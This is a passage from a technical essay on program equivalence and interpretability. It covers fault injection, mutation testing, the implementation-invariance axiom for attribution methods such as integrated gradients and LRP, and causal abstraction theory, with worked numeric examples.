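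The two tools count different instructions as arithmetic. LLVM's intermediate code has a special instruction for computing memory addresses, while machine code uses ordinary additions and multiplications or computes the address as part of the memory access itself. Many of the arithmetic instructions in bzip2's machine code therefore compute addresses, and a wrong address is likely to crash the program. Comparison instructions match much more closely. Each tool counted about 38 million of them per run of bzip2, and the two tools' crash rates for comparisons differed by at most one percentage point on all six programs.

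Georgakoudis and colleagues later reported that injecting faults into intermediate code was significantly less accurate than injecting them into machine code. *Improving the Accuracy of IR-level Fault Injection* (Palazzi, Li and colleagues, 2020) traced the disagreement to a change Georgakoudis and colleagues had made to the machine-code injector, PINFI, that let it flip bits the program never reads. If a program uses only 64 bits of a 128-bit register, half of the flips in that register have no effect. The comparison was unfair because LLFI, the intermediate-code injector, still flipped only bits the program reads.

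Palazzi and colleagues then ran a larger comparison on 25 programs at four optimisation levels. Each tool made 1,000 flips per program per level, or 100,000 flips per tool. The table shows the average gap between the two tools' rates, in percentage points, and the correlation between their rankings of the programs, where 1 means the same order.

| Level | Wrong output: average gap | Wrong output: rank correlation | Crash: average gap | Crash: rank correlation |
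|---|---|---|---|---|
| -O0 | 2.2 | 0.96 | 6.4 | 0.84 |
| -O1 | 5.0 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.62 |
| -O2 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| -O3 | 4.4 | 0.94 | 11.7 | 0.67 |

The difference in wrong outputs between LLFI and PINFI was not statistically significant at any optimization level. For crashes, the paper describes the tools as comparable only at -O0, though even there the difference was significant (p = 0.02). At -O3, the paper's fitted line predicts that a program with a 40% crash rate under LLFI will have a rate of about 26% under PINFI.

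Their explanation is that wrong outputs come mostly from errors in the flow of data, which the last stage of compilation largely preserves. Crashes come mostly from bad addresses, and this stage changes how the program uses memory, for instance by deciding which variables to keep in registers. In support, they found that crash rates correlated with the share of instructions that compute addresses.

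The agreement on wrong outputs is between overall rates, not individual errors. Two versions of a program could each produce wrong output after 10% of flips without any flip in one corresponding to a flip in the other. Matching individual errors requires a way to identify the same error in both versions. *BitIR* (2026), a tool that injects faults into the intermediate code of graphics-processor programs, numbers the possible injection sites in a fixed order, so experiments are repeatable only while the intermediate code stays the same.

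The comparison also starts late in the compilation process. LLVM performs many of its optimisations on the intermediate code, so by the time LLFI flips a bit, the compiler may already have folded constants and merged repeated computations. The results show that the final stage of compilation mostly preserves the chance of a random error silently corrupting the output, but they don't cover the earlier stages.

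### Different edits, identical machine code

In mutation testing, testers make small changes to a program's source code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and check whether their tests detect the change. Each altered program is called a mutant. Some mutants compute the same function as the original, so no test of inputs and outputs can detect them, and testers waste time trying.

Papadakis, Jia and colleagues, in *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, looked for such mutants by compiling everything and checking for identical machine code. They made 129,161 mutants from parts of six C programs, including Git and the text editor Vim, and compiled them with gcc 4.8 at four settings. With at least one setting, 9,551 mutants (7.4%) compiled to the same code as the original program. A further 27,163 (21%) were redundant because they compiled to the same code as another mutant of the same function. Approximate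 shares for each setting follow.

| Setting | Same code as the original | Redundant with another mutant |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 3.6% | 17% |
| -O (the same as -O1) | 6.4% | 20% |
| -O2 | 6.1% | 21% |
| -O3 | 6.2% | 21% |

The earlier example of constant folding shows how this can happen. The program sets `width` to 4 and computes `area` as `width * width + x`. One of the study's mutation rules replaces a constant with 1, −1, 0 or its own negative, among other values. Changing 4 to −4 has no effect on the area, and changing it to 1 or −1 makes the area 1 + x. In an unoptimised build, each of these edits stores a different number in `width`. But if nothing else uses `width`, an optimiser can fold the multiplication and delete the variable. The −4 version then compiles to the same code as the original, and the 1 and −1 versions, which are distinct interventions on `width` in the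 source, compile to the same code as each other.

About four-fifths of the mutants in the 21% were already redundant without optimisation. Almost two-thirds of the mutants that had a duplicate came from the rule for replacing constants, which can make the same change twice. For example, if the original constant is 1, replacing it with 0 and subtracting 1 from it both give 0. The share of mutants that match the original program is better evidence of the effect of optimisation, because it rises by more than two-thirds when optimisation is on.

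When two different programs compile to the same machine code, the causal claims on which they differ can't all survive compilation. Suppose a loop counts i up from 0 in steps of 1 and continues while i < 10, and a mutant of it continues while i ≠ 10. Both loops run ten times, but if we set i to 12 partway through, the original stops and the mutant keeps going. If a compiler produces the same code for both, that code can't respond in both ways, so the claim about what happens when i is set to 12 must fail to carry over from at least one of the two sources.

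Papadakis and colleagues also tested their method on 18 programs for which other researchers had identified 990 equivalent mutants by hand. It found 10% of them without optimisation and 30% at -O2. The success rate depended on why a mutant was equivalent. The method found 6% of those in unreachable code, 25% of those whose change made no immediate difference to the program's state, and 45% of those that changed the state but could never affect the output. For the mutants it found in this last group, the edit changes an internal value in the source program, but the machine code is the same with or without the edit.

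The results also depend on the language. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) extended the study to Java, where 5.7% of mutants matched the original and 5.4% were redundant with another mutant. The method found about 54% of the known equivalent Java mutants.

At -O2, gcc produced different machine code for about 70% of the mutants identified by hand as computing the same function as the original program. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as the choice of a register, so we can't conclude that 70% of the causal differences survived. But gcc is clearly far from compiling all equivalent programs to the same machine code.

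## Should attribution scores depend on how a network is implemented?

A neural network is a program too, and its users often want to know which parts of an input were responsible for the output. An attribution method divides the output among the input features, such as the pixels of an image, and gives each feature a score. Many methods compare the output with the network's output on a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. If an image classifier returns 0.9 for "dog" on a photograph and 0.1 on an all-black baseline, such a method divides the difference of 0.8 among the pixels.

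In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed implementation invariance as an axiom for attribution methods. If two networks return the same output on every input, a method must give their features the same scores, so the scores must be extensional. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two settings of the parameters can compute the same function. Training may end at either setting, depending on where it starts, and they think this shouldn't affect the scores.

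A method that gave every feature a score of 0 would satisfy this axiom, so "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" adds another, called sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

### Gradients and the chain rule

The simplest invariant score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Computers usually calculate it with the chain rule, multiplying the rates along each route from input to output through the intermediate variables, then adding the products. These steps differ between programs, but programs for the same function have the same gradient because it depends only on the outputs for nearby inputs.

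We can check this on programs A and B, which compute (x + 1)² − 1 and x(x + 2). A computes u = x + 1, v = u² and y = v − 1. Multiplying the derivatives of these steps gives a gradient of 1 × 2u × 1, or 2x + 2. B computes w = x + 2 and y = xw. Here x contributes w to the gradient directly and x through its effect on w, which also adds up to 2x + 2. At x = 3, both gradients are 8.

Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom, however. Suppose a network computes the smaller of x and 1. As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

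IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Here F is the function the network computes, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The formula depends on the network only through the gradients of F, so it satisfies implementation invariance.

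### Why finite differences fail

Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), also work backwards through a network, but they use finite changes or values instead of rates. Unlike rates, the effects of finite changes along separate routes may not add up to the total effect. In the earlier example where x goes from 3 to 5 in program B, 4 of the rise of 20 in y appears only when both routes are open. That 4 is the change in x multiplied by the change in w. If x changed by 0.001, this product would be only a millionth, which is why the chain rule can ignore it. A method that works with finite changes needs a rule for where to count the 4 in program B, but not in program A, which has only one route.

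DeepLIFT compares each unit's input and output with their values on the baseline, and uses the change in output divided by the change in input as a slope. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as replacing the gradient at each nonlinear step with an average gradient, and notes that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for average gradients. LRP breaks the network's output down into scores for single inputs. In its basic form, each unit passes its score back to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) extended LRP to a wider class of networks in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*.

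Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks on which both methods break the axiom:

```
Network 1                Network 2

p := max(x1, 0)          p := max(x1 - 1, 0)
q := max(x2, 0)          q := max(x2, 0)
r := p - 1 - q           r := p - q
y := max(r, 0)           y := max(r, 0)
```

The networks differ only in when they subtract 1. If x1 is at least 1, r has the same value in both. If x1 is less than 1, r is never positive in either, so both return 0. When x1 is 3 and x2 is 1, both return 1. The baseline sets both inputs to 0, which gives an output of 0.

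| Method | Network 1: x1 | Network 1: x2 | Network 2: x1 | Network 2: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 3 × ½ and x2 a score of −1 × ½ in both networks. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), r is positive only in the second half, where the gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2.

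DeepLIFT gives the same scores for Network 1 through a different calculation. As r goes from −1 to 1, y goes from 0 to 1, so the last step has a slope of ½, which applies to both inputs. In Network 2, r and y both go from 0 to 1, so the last step has a slope of 1. The first step has a slope of ⅔, because x1 − 1 rises by 3 while p rises by only 2. This slope applies only to x1, so the scores are 3 × ⅔ = 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

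LRP divides the output of 1 in proportion to what p and q contribute to r. In Network 1, they contribute 3 and −1, which add up to 2, so the scores are 3/2 and −1/2. In Network 2, they contribute 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

### The axiom's part in the uniqueness theorems

Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy all four of these axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores) and dummy (a feature that never affects the output gets 0). They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike.

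*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim was false. The claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but networks don't have these restrictions. The theorem covers only paths on which each feature moves steadily towards its final value, yet paths that double back satisfy the same four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving features towards their final values never lowers the output. The second claim was also false, since other researchers had found different path methods that treat interchangeable features alike.

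*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives several replacements, with proofs. According to one, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and "symmetric monotonicity" for sufficiently smooth functions. Symmetric monotonicity means roughly that if the output responds more strongly to one feature than to another, the first feature gets a higher score per unit of change.

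Implementation invariance comes first in their list of axioms, but none of the theorems lists it as a condition. Their definition of an attribution method already guarantees it, because the method takes only an input, a baseline and the function F. (Lundstrom and colleagues remark in a footnote that a wider definition could include the implementation.) The theorems therefore single out integrated gradients only among methods that ignore the implementation, and give no reason to prefer it to a method that depends on the implementation.

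Invariant methods can also disagree with each other. Suppose a network computes the volume of a box from its height and the side of its square base. If the side is 2 and the height is 3, the volume is 12. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 8 to the side and 4 to the height. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of switching the features from baseline to input, gives 6 to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find uneven divisions like 8 and 4 more equitable, since computing the volume means multiplying by the side twice and by the height once. But integrated gradients would give the same 8 and 4 for a lookup table of volumes, which does no multiplication.

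Even a method that ignores how the program is implemented can depend on our choice of input variables. If we give the network the area of the base instead of its side, the volume is area times height, and integrated gradients gives area and height a score of 6 each. One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's axioms requires the scores to stay the same when we change units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but replacing side with area is not a change of units.

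Other invariant methods include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs, and SHAP and LIME, which use only a model's outputs. Researchers still use the axiom. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), for example, includes proofs that its new scores satisfy it.

### Accidents of coding or differences of mechanism?

Many differences between networks seem incidental. For example, many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which after training multiply each value by a constant and add another. A designer can merge such a layer into a neighbouring linear layer without changing the function, much as a compiler folds constants. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, point out that these layers cause methods such as LRP to break the axiom. They therefore merge the layers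 before computing the scores. This generally improved the explanations for every type of network they tested, although the effect depended on how they measured quality. Merging restores invariance only for the rewritings it undoes, and it would not give Networks 1 and 2 the same form.

Someone could also exploit the problem on purpose. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a rewriting that preserves a network's function but causes one version of LRP to give nearly all the credit to parts of the image that are disconnected from the output. The rewriting adds units whose contributions cancel. Here is a small network that works in the same way:

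```
Original          Rewritten

y := x1           p := x1 + 10 * x2
                  q := 10 * x2
                  y := p - q
```

If both inputs are 1, both networks return 1. This version of LRP counts only positive contributions, so in the rewritten network all the credit goes back to p. Since p receives 1 from x1 and 10 from x2, x2 gets 10/11 of the credit, although changing x2 never changes y. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 in both networks.

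LRP's scores are wrong as a measure of which inputs the output depends on. But x2 does have effects inside the rewritten network. If x2 drops to 0 while q stays at 10, y falls to −9, so x2 = 1 is an actual cause of y = 1 by Halpern's definition. The extra units also matter to an engineer who wants to shrink the network, because deleting q changes y from 1 to 11. Pahde and colleagues note that methods like LRP treat a prediction as the result of messages passing between units, so their scores depend on the network's structure by design.

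This is a good reason to want explanations that differ when mechanisms differ, but it is a weak defense of LRP. Readers can't tell from a score of 10/11 for x2 that p and q exist, let alone that they cancel, and most would take the score to mean that changing x2 changes the output. An explanation that depends on internal variables should name them, and scores that mention only inputs and outputs should satisfy the axiom.

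### Interactions and internal units

Integrated gradients omits a good deal of information even about the function a network computes. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that scores for single features can't represent interactions between them. For example, with binary inputs, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 if both are the same. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 whether both are 1 or both are 0.

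*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) recovers the interactions without giving up invariance. It applies integrated gradients a second time, to the scores from the first, to measure how much one feature's score depends on the other feature. When both inputs are 1, each feature has a separate effect of 0.5 and the interaction contributes −0.5 for each feature, so the total is 0. When both inputs are 0, all these numbers are 0.

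Janizek and colleagues criticise a rival method that finds interactions by inspecting the weights in a network's first layer, because two networks that compute the same function may have very different first layers. In the rewritten network above, x1 and x2 both feed into p, but the function is just x1, so the two features don't interact. To find out where a network combines two features, though, we have to look inside it, and the answer will vary between equivalent networks.

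The same goes for asking which internal unit did the work. An extensional score can't answer this, because a unit in one network may have no counterpart in another. *How important is a neuron* introduces a measure called conductance, the amount of attribution that flows through a hidden unit. We split the network at one layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the units in that layer and G computes the output from them. The share of feature i's score that passes through unit j is

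IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂Hⱼ) × (∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dt

where the derivatives follow the same straight line as before. Unit j's conductance is the sum of its shares over all the features. If we instead add up one feature's shares over all the units, we get its ordinary score. The total is therefore invariant, but the division among units isn't. In program A, as x goes from 0 to 3, all 15 units of output pass through u. In program B, 4.5 pass through w and 10.5 take the direct route.

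Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance by setting internal units to 0, which is an intervention. In one convolutional layer of ResNet-152, an image classifier, zeroing units from highest to lowest average conductance quickly destroyed the network's accuracy. Zeroing them from lowest to highest did less damage than zeroing them in random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

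They also adapted the measure to find the units responsible for the scores in one part of an image. For a picture with two traffic lights, they ranked the units in a convolutional layer by their contribution to the scores around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the high scores moved to the left-hand light. So these units affected how much the network relied on the right-hand light. This finding applies to the network they tested, but not to every network that computes the same function. Extending it would require a way to match units between networks, such as causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions.

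### A causal graph over the inputs

A network's input features often affect each other outside the network. In a cell, for example, proteins called transcription factors control how active genes are. If a network predicts a cell's state from the activity of its genes, integrated gradients may credit a gene that the network uses directly but not the transcription factor that controls it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lets the user supply a causal graph over the input features. Its method fits a model of how each feature depends on its causes, then divides each feature's score into a direct part and a part that passes through the features it affects.

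Suppose a network computes 3 × x2 and ignores x1. With x1 = 1, x2 = 5 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 15, and integrated gradients assigns all of it to x2. If the causal graph has an arrow from x1 to x2, and each unit of x1 adds 2 to x2, then x1 accounts for 2 of the 5 units of x2. It gets a score of 6, and x2 keeps 9 for the other 3 units. If the arrow runs from x2 to x1 instead, x2 gets all 15 again.

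A feature that the network never uses can therefore get a nonzero score, which breaks the dummy axiom. Michiels and colleagues intend this. Their proof of implementation invariance assumes that the causal graph and the function relating each feature to its causes stay fixed. They say this is not an extra restriction, because the axiom compares two models under the same set-up, and that changing the graph "is meant to change attributions".

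The graph improves the scores when the question is about causes outside the network. In tests on artificial data with known causal effects, the new method ranked features that had no causes of their own almost perfectly, while integrated gradients did much worse. On data from immune cells exposed to interferon, where only an approximate graph was available, the new method ranked the transcription factors that responded to the treatment higher than integrated gradients and one other method did. Those two methods were better at finding the genes whose activity had changed. Removing or reversing arrows in the graph made the new method's scores worse, but adding false arrows did little harm. Michiels and colleagues describe the method as true to the data rather than to the model, and they don't recommend it for debugging.

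The scores no longer depend on the network's own computational graph, but they depend on a graph of the world that somebody has to supply. We can see where that dependence has gone by writing the assumed cause into the program:

```
x2 := 2 * x1 + e
y := 3 * x2
```

Here e is the part of x2 that x1 doesn't explain. If x1 is 1 and e is 3, then x2 is 5 and y is 15, as before. Ordinary integrated gradients now gives 6 to x1 and 9 to e, the same numbers that the causal version gave to x1 and x2. The scores are extensional again, but the function is now 6·x1 + 3·e instead of 3·x2. If we thought x2 caused x1, we would write a program for a different function. So in this example, choosing a graph over the inputs amounts to choosing which function to explain.

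Ordinary integrated gradients also relies on an assumption, which is that no feature affects another. This is reasonable for a question about the network, because anyone who runs it can set each input separately. But in a living cell, changing a transcription factor also changes the expression of the genes it controls, so the assumption can lead to the wrong answer about what drives the cell's behaviour.

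## Does causal abstraction yield claims that survive a change of program?

To apply a finding about one program's internal variables to another program, we have to match the two programs' variables. Causal abstraction matches them by the effects of interventions. Comparing their names or their values in ordinary runs isn't enough, as the compiler examples showed. If two programs share a coarser model in this sense, whatever that model implies about its own interventions is true of both.

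### Exact transformations, groupings and translations

Let L be a detailed causal model and H a coarser one. A map τ converts states of L into states of H, and a map ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an exact transformation if it makes no difference whether we intervene first or convert first:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω covers.

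A "run" is the set of values that all the variables end up with. Every state and intervention of H must have a counterpart in L, but some of those in L may have none in H. Geiger and colleagues allow operations that replace a variable's equation with another, as well as those that set the variable to a fixed value.

Constructive abstraction is the special case where we get H by ignoring distinctions in L. We sort the variables of L into separate groups, one for each variable of H, and may leave some out. The value of each variable of H depends only on its own group, and interventions set whole groups. For example, a neural network might have two units, p := max(x1 − x2, 0) and q := max(x2 − x1, 0), where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. Both units are 0 if the inputs match, and otherwise one of them is 1. We can combine them into a single variable that is 1 if p = q and 0 if not. Setting p and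 q to 0 corresponds to setting this variable to 1.

A translation re-describes the states of a model one to one in different variables, so it loses no information. For example, we can replace two numbers with their sum and difference. To find the equation for a new variable, we convert the new variables back into the old ones, apply the old equations and convert the result.

Geiger and colleagues combine the two ideas. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if we can get H by translating L and then grouping the translated variables. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under a permitted translation.

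### Which compiler steps are abstractions?

Some program changes add detail and others remove it, so either the original program or the changed one can be an abstraction of the other. The table classifies changes from the earlier sections, treating each assignment as a separate variable.

| Change | How the old and new programs are related |
|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | Each is a translation of the other |
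| Extracting an expression into a variable | The old program is a constructive abstraction of the new one |
| Splitting a 64-bit write into two 32-bit writes | The old program is a constructive abstraction of the new one |
| Deleting unused variables | The new program is a constructive abstraction of the old one |
| Merging two calls to g | The new program is a constructive abstraction of the old one |
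| Substituting a lookup table | The new program is a constructive abstraction of the old one |
| Partial evaluation | The new program is a constructive abstraction of the old one with the known inputs held fixed |
| Constant folding that keeps the constant | Neither is an abstraction of the other |
| Replacing program A with program B | Neither is an abstraction of the other |

For the merged calls, we group a and b into t, and states where a and b differ have no counterpart.

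Constant folding is not an abstraction, because setting `width` changes the output of the source program but not of the folded one. No translation that leaves the input and output unchanged can remove this difference. But if the compiler then deletes `width`, the result is a constructive abstraction of the source that ignores `width`. A sequence of steps can therefore be an abstraction even if one of the steps isn't.

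Programs A and B differ in a similar way on input 0, where setting u changes A's output but setting w doesn't change B's. However, they share a coarser model that contains only x and y. This model is a constructive abstraction of every program for the same function, and claims about it are the extensional claims.

A real compiler adds and removes detail. It might merge a and b into t, then split t into two halves to fit a 32-bit processor. Neither the source nor the machine code is an abstraction of the other, but the intermediate program containing t is an abstraction of both, so claims about t are true of both.

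### Two circuits for one function

Geiger and colleagues illustrate translation with two circuits that compute the same function of four bits. The output is 1 if the first and second pairs of bits both match, or if neither does. The symbol "==" gives 1 if its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise.

```
Circuit M                Circuit M*

B1 := A1 == A2           D1 := A1 == A2
B2 := A3 == A4           D2 := (A1 == A2) == (A3 == A4)
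C  := B1 == B2           C  := D2
```

M compares the pairs separately and then compares the results. In M*, D2 computes the full result in one step, C copies it, and nothing uses D1. Setting B1 can change the output of M, but setting D1 never changes the output of M*.

Even so, M is a translation of M*. We let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 agree and 0 if they don't. D2 records whether D1 matches the comparison of A3 with A4, so checking whether D1 and D2 agree recovers that comparison, which is B2's value in M. The conversion is one to one, because we can recover D2 by checking whether B1 and B2 agree.

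To imitate setting B1 to 0, we first set D1 to 0 in M*, since B1 is D1. B2 must still respond to A3 and A4 as before, and D2 must still record whether B1 and B2 agree. With B1 at 0, they agree exactly when A3 and A4 differ. So we replace the equation for D2 with the exclusive-or of A3 and A4, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The table shows the operations applied to the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0.

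| Circuit and operation | B1 or D1 | B2 or D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, untouched | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M, B1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M*, untouched | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M*, D1 set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M*, D1 set to 0 and D2 replaced by the exclusive-or of A3 and A4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting D1 and D2 to constants cannot reproduce the intervention, because D2 must still depend on A3 and A4. The simplest possible intervention on M therefore corresponds to changing how the variables in M* depend on one another.

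These operations still combine properly. If we set B1 to 0 and B2 to 1 in M, the output is 0. Performing the matching operations on M* in either order sets both D1 and D2 to 0. Translations always preserve this modularity, which is one reason Geiger and colleagues take them seriously as a guide to controlling a system.

Dead-code elimination gives some support to the intuition that M* doesn't really run the algorithm in M. A compiler can delete D1 because nothing in M* uses it, which leaves a circuit with six bits and 64 possible states. M has seven bits and 128 possible states. Translating keeps the number of states the same and grouping can't increase it, so M is not an abstraction of the smaller circuit. Whether M* implements M therefore depends on a variable that nothing in M* uses.

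### Effects that carry up and down

If we know that one model is an abstraction of another, we can transfer some causal claims between them without checking them again. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, prove results of this kind for causal spaces, an extension of probability theory that specifies how a system responds when we set any group of its variables. In a perfect abstraction, a single function converts every state of the detailed system into a state of the coarse one, and every coarse state comes from at least one detailed state. Each detailed variable is assigned to one coarse variable. As before, intervening on the detailed system and then converting gives the same result as converting first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse system.

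They distinguish three cases. U has no effect on V if setting U never changes V, whatever else we hold fixed. It has an active effect if setting U by itself changes V, and a dormant effect if V changes only when we also intervene elsewhere. Under a perfect abstraction:

- If one group of detailed variables has no effect on another, the corresponding coarse variables have no effect either.
- If one coarse variable has an active effect on another, the corresponding detailed variables do too.

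An active effect in the coarse model implies a change in the detailed one. Suppose setting U to some value in the coarse model changes V. Some detailed state corresponds to that value, so we can set U's detailed variables to match it. Converting the result back to the coarse model must give the changed V, so at least one variable in V's detailed group must have changed.

Neither statement holds in reverse. For example, deleting `d` from the program `d := x; y := 7` leaves only `y := 7`. If we group `d` and `y` and let the group's coarse value be just `y`, then `x` affects the group in the original program but affects nothing after the deletion. A programmer who finds an effect in the shortened program can conclude that the original has one too, but finding no effect there doesn't show that the original has none.

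These results don't cover the merged calls to g, because a perfect abstraction must convert every detailed state.

Buchholz and colleagues also consider adding variables to a model. This can reveal an effect that cancels out in the smaller model, as the effects of x through a and b cancelled out in the program with two calls to g.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that, in a perfect abstraction, the detailed system and the map together allow at most one set of causal facts in the coarse model. Two people who disagree about those facts must therefore disagree about the map or about the detailed system.

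*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a general definition that covers several rival definitions of abstraction. It describes a model by the queries we can use it to answer, such as "what is the output for this input if we set this variable?" An abstraction pairs each coarse query with at least one detailed query, and converting the detailed answer must give the coarse one. We can specify the pairing in either direction. Going from detailed to coarse is useful for particular interventions, because many detailed settings can have the same coarse counterpart.

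They prove that abstractions of each kind compose. For example, a compiler might delete unused variables and then replace the resulting program with a lookup table. If each new program is an abstraction of the one before it, we can convert interventions on the original program directly into interventions on the table.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, which matches each equation in the coarse model to an arrangement of equations in the detailed model. A compiler that translates each line of source code into its own block of instructions would satisfy it. The stronger relation excludes some pairs of models that match as wholes but not equation by equation. They leave open how often it holds in practice.

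### If any translation is allowed

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if abstraction-under-translation places no limits on the translation, then under five assumptions every neural network implements every algorithm for the task it solves. We therefore learn almost nothing about a network by showing that it implements an algorithm in this sense. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar triviality arguments against simpler accounts of computation.

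The theorem concerns interchange interventions, which give a variable a value it would have on some other input. Its translations work on one layer of the network at a time and leave the inputs and outputs alone. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, like the integers or all finite strings of text.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
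3. Every layer has states that would produce each possible output.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network, with a unit for each variable, in the right order, and at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Treating program B as a small network shows how the proof works. The hidden layer has two units, k = x (a copy of the input) and w = x + 2, and the output is k × w. Can this network implement program A's algorithm, which stores u = x + 1 and returns u² − 1? B failed earlier because its last line used the input x itself, which an intervention on u had to leave unchanged. Now that the hidden layer contains a copy of the input, the translation can mix k with w.

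On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the hidden layer holds (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4). We describe each state by two new numbers, u = x + 1 and r = x, so (0, 2) becomes u = 1 and r = 0. If the input is 0 and we set u to 6, the algorithm should return 35. No ordinary run produces u = 6 with r = 0, so we can choose which hidden state this combination stands for. We pick an unused state whose two values multiply to 35, such as (2, 17.5). If the input is 1 and we set u to 6, we pick another such state, such as (4, 8.75).

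If the units can hold any real number, we never run out of such states, and we can extend the list to a one-to-one translation of the whole layer. Every interchange intervention on u then gives the output the algorithm predicts. The outputs match only because we worked out each answer ourselves and built the translation around it.

The example also shows why the assumptions matter. The layer couldn't lose information, because r had to identify the input, and we needed a second unit to hold r. We also needed many unused states for each output. If the units could hold only integers, just eight pairs would have a product of 35, and we would soon run out of unused pairs.

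Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are realistic. They prove, for example, that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) almost certainly loses no information about its input when its weights are first set at random. Their argument treats units as holding exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem implies that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be found with distributed alignment search, which trains a translation so that interchange interventions on a network give the outputs that a chosen algorithm predicts. They scored each translation by how often it succeeded on cases not used in training.

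One task was a version of circuit M's in which each of the four inputs was a list of four numbers instead of a bit. The networks had three layers and solved the task more than 99% of the time. With linear translations, the algorithm in M was much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a more flexible, non-linear translation, success was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers under linear translations doesn't reveal where the network does its comparing. The most flexible translations succeeded over 80% of the time even on a network with random weights.

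For one algorithm, which copies the first input into a variable and then computes the answer directly, every kind of translation succeeded on only about 50% of cases. The theorem implies that a suitable translation exists for a network that solves the task perfectly, but further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggested that the ones they used were too small to represent it.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was mentioned first or second. The two largest models learned the task and the two smallest didn't. With a non-linear translation, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size when the weights were still random.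 The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a large enough translation gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained network doesn't, so much of the ability to solve it must come from the translation. Linear translations followed the largest model's performance more closely, although even they sometimes scored higher than the model. The learned non-linear translation failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training.

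### Parasite features

Restricting translations to linear ones blocks the construction in the theorem, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear translations can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They begin with a thought experiment, which we can write as a program:

```
g := 1 if the subject is female, otherwise -1
n := 1 if the subject is plural, otherwise -1
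verb := "are" if n > 0, otherwise "is"
```

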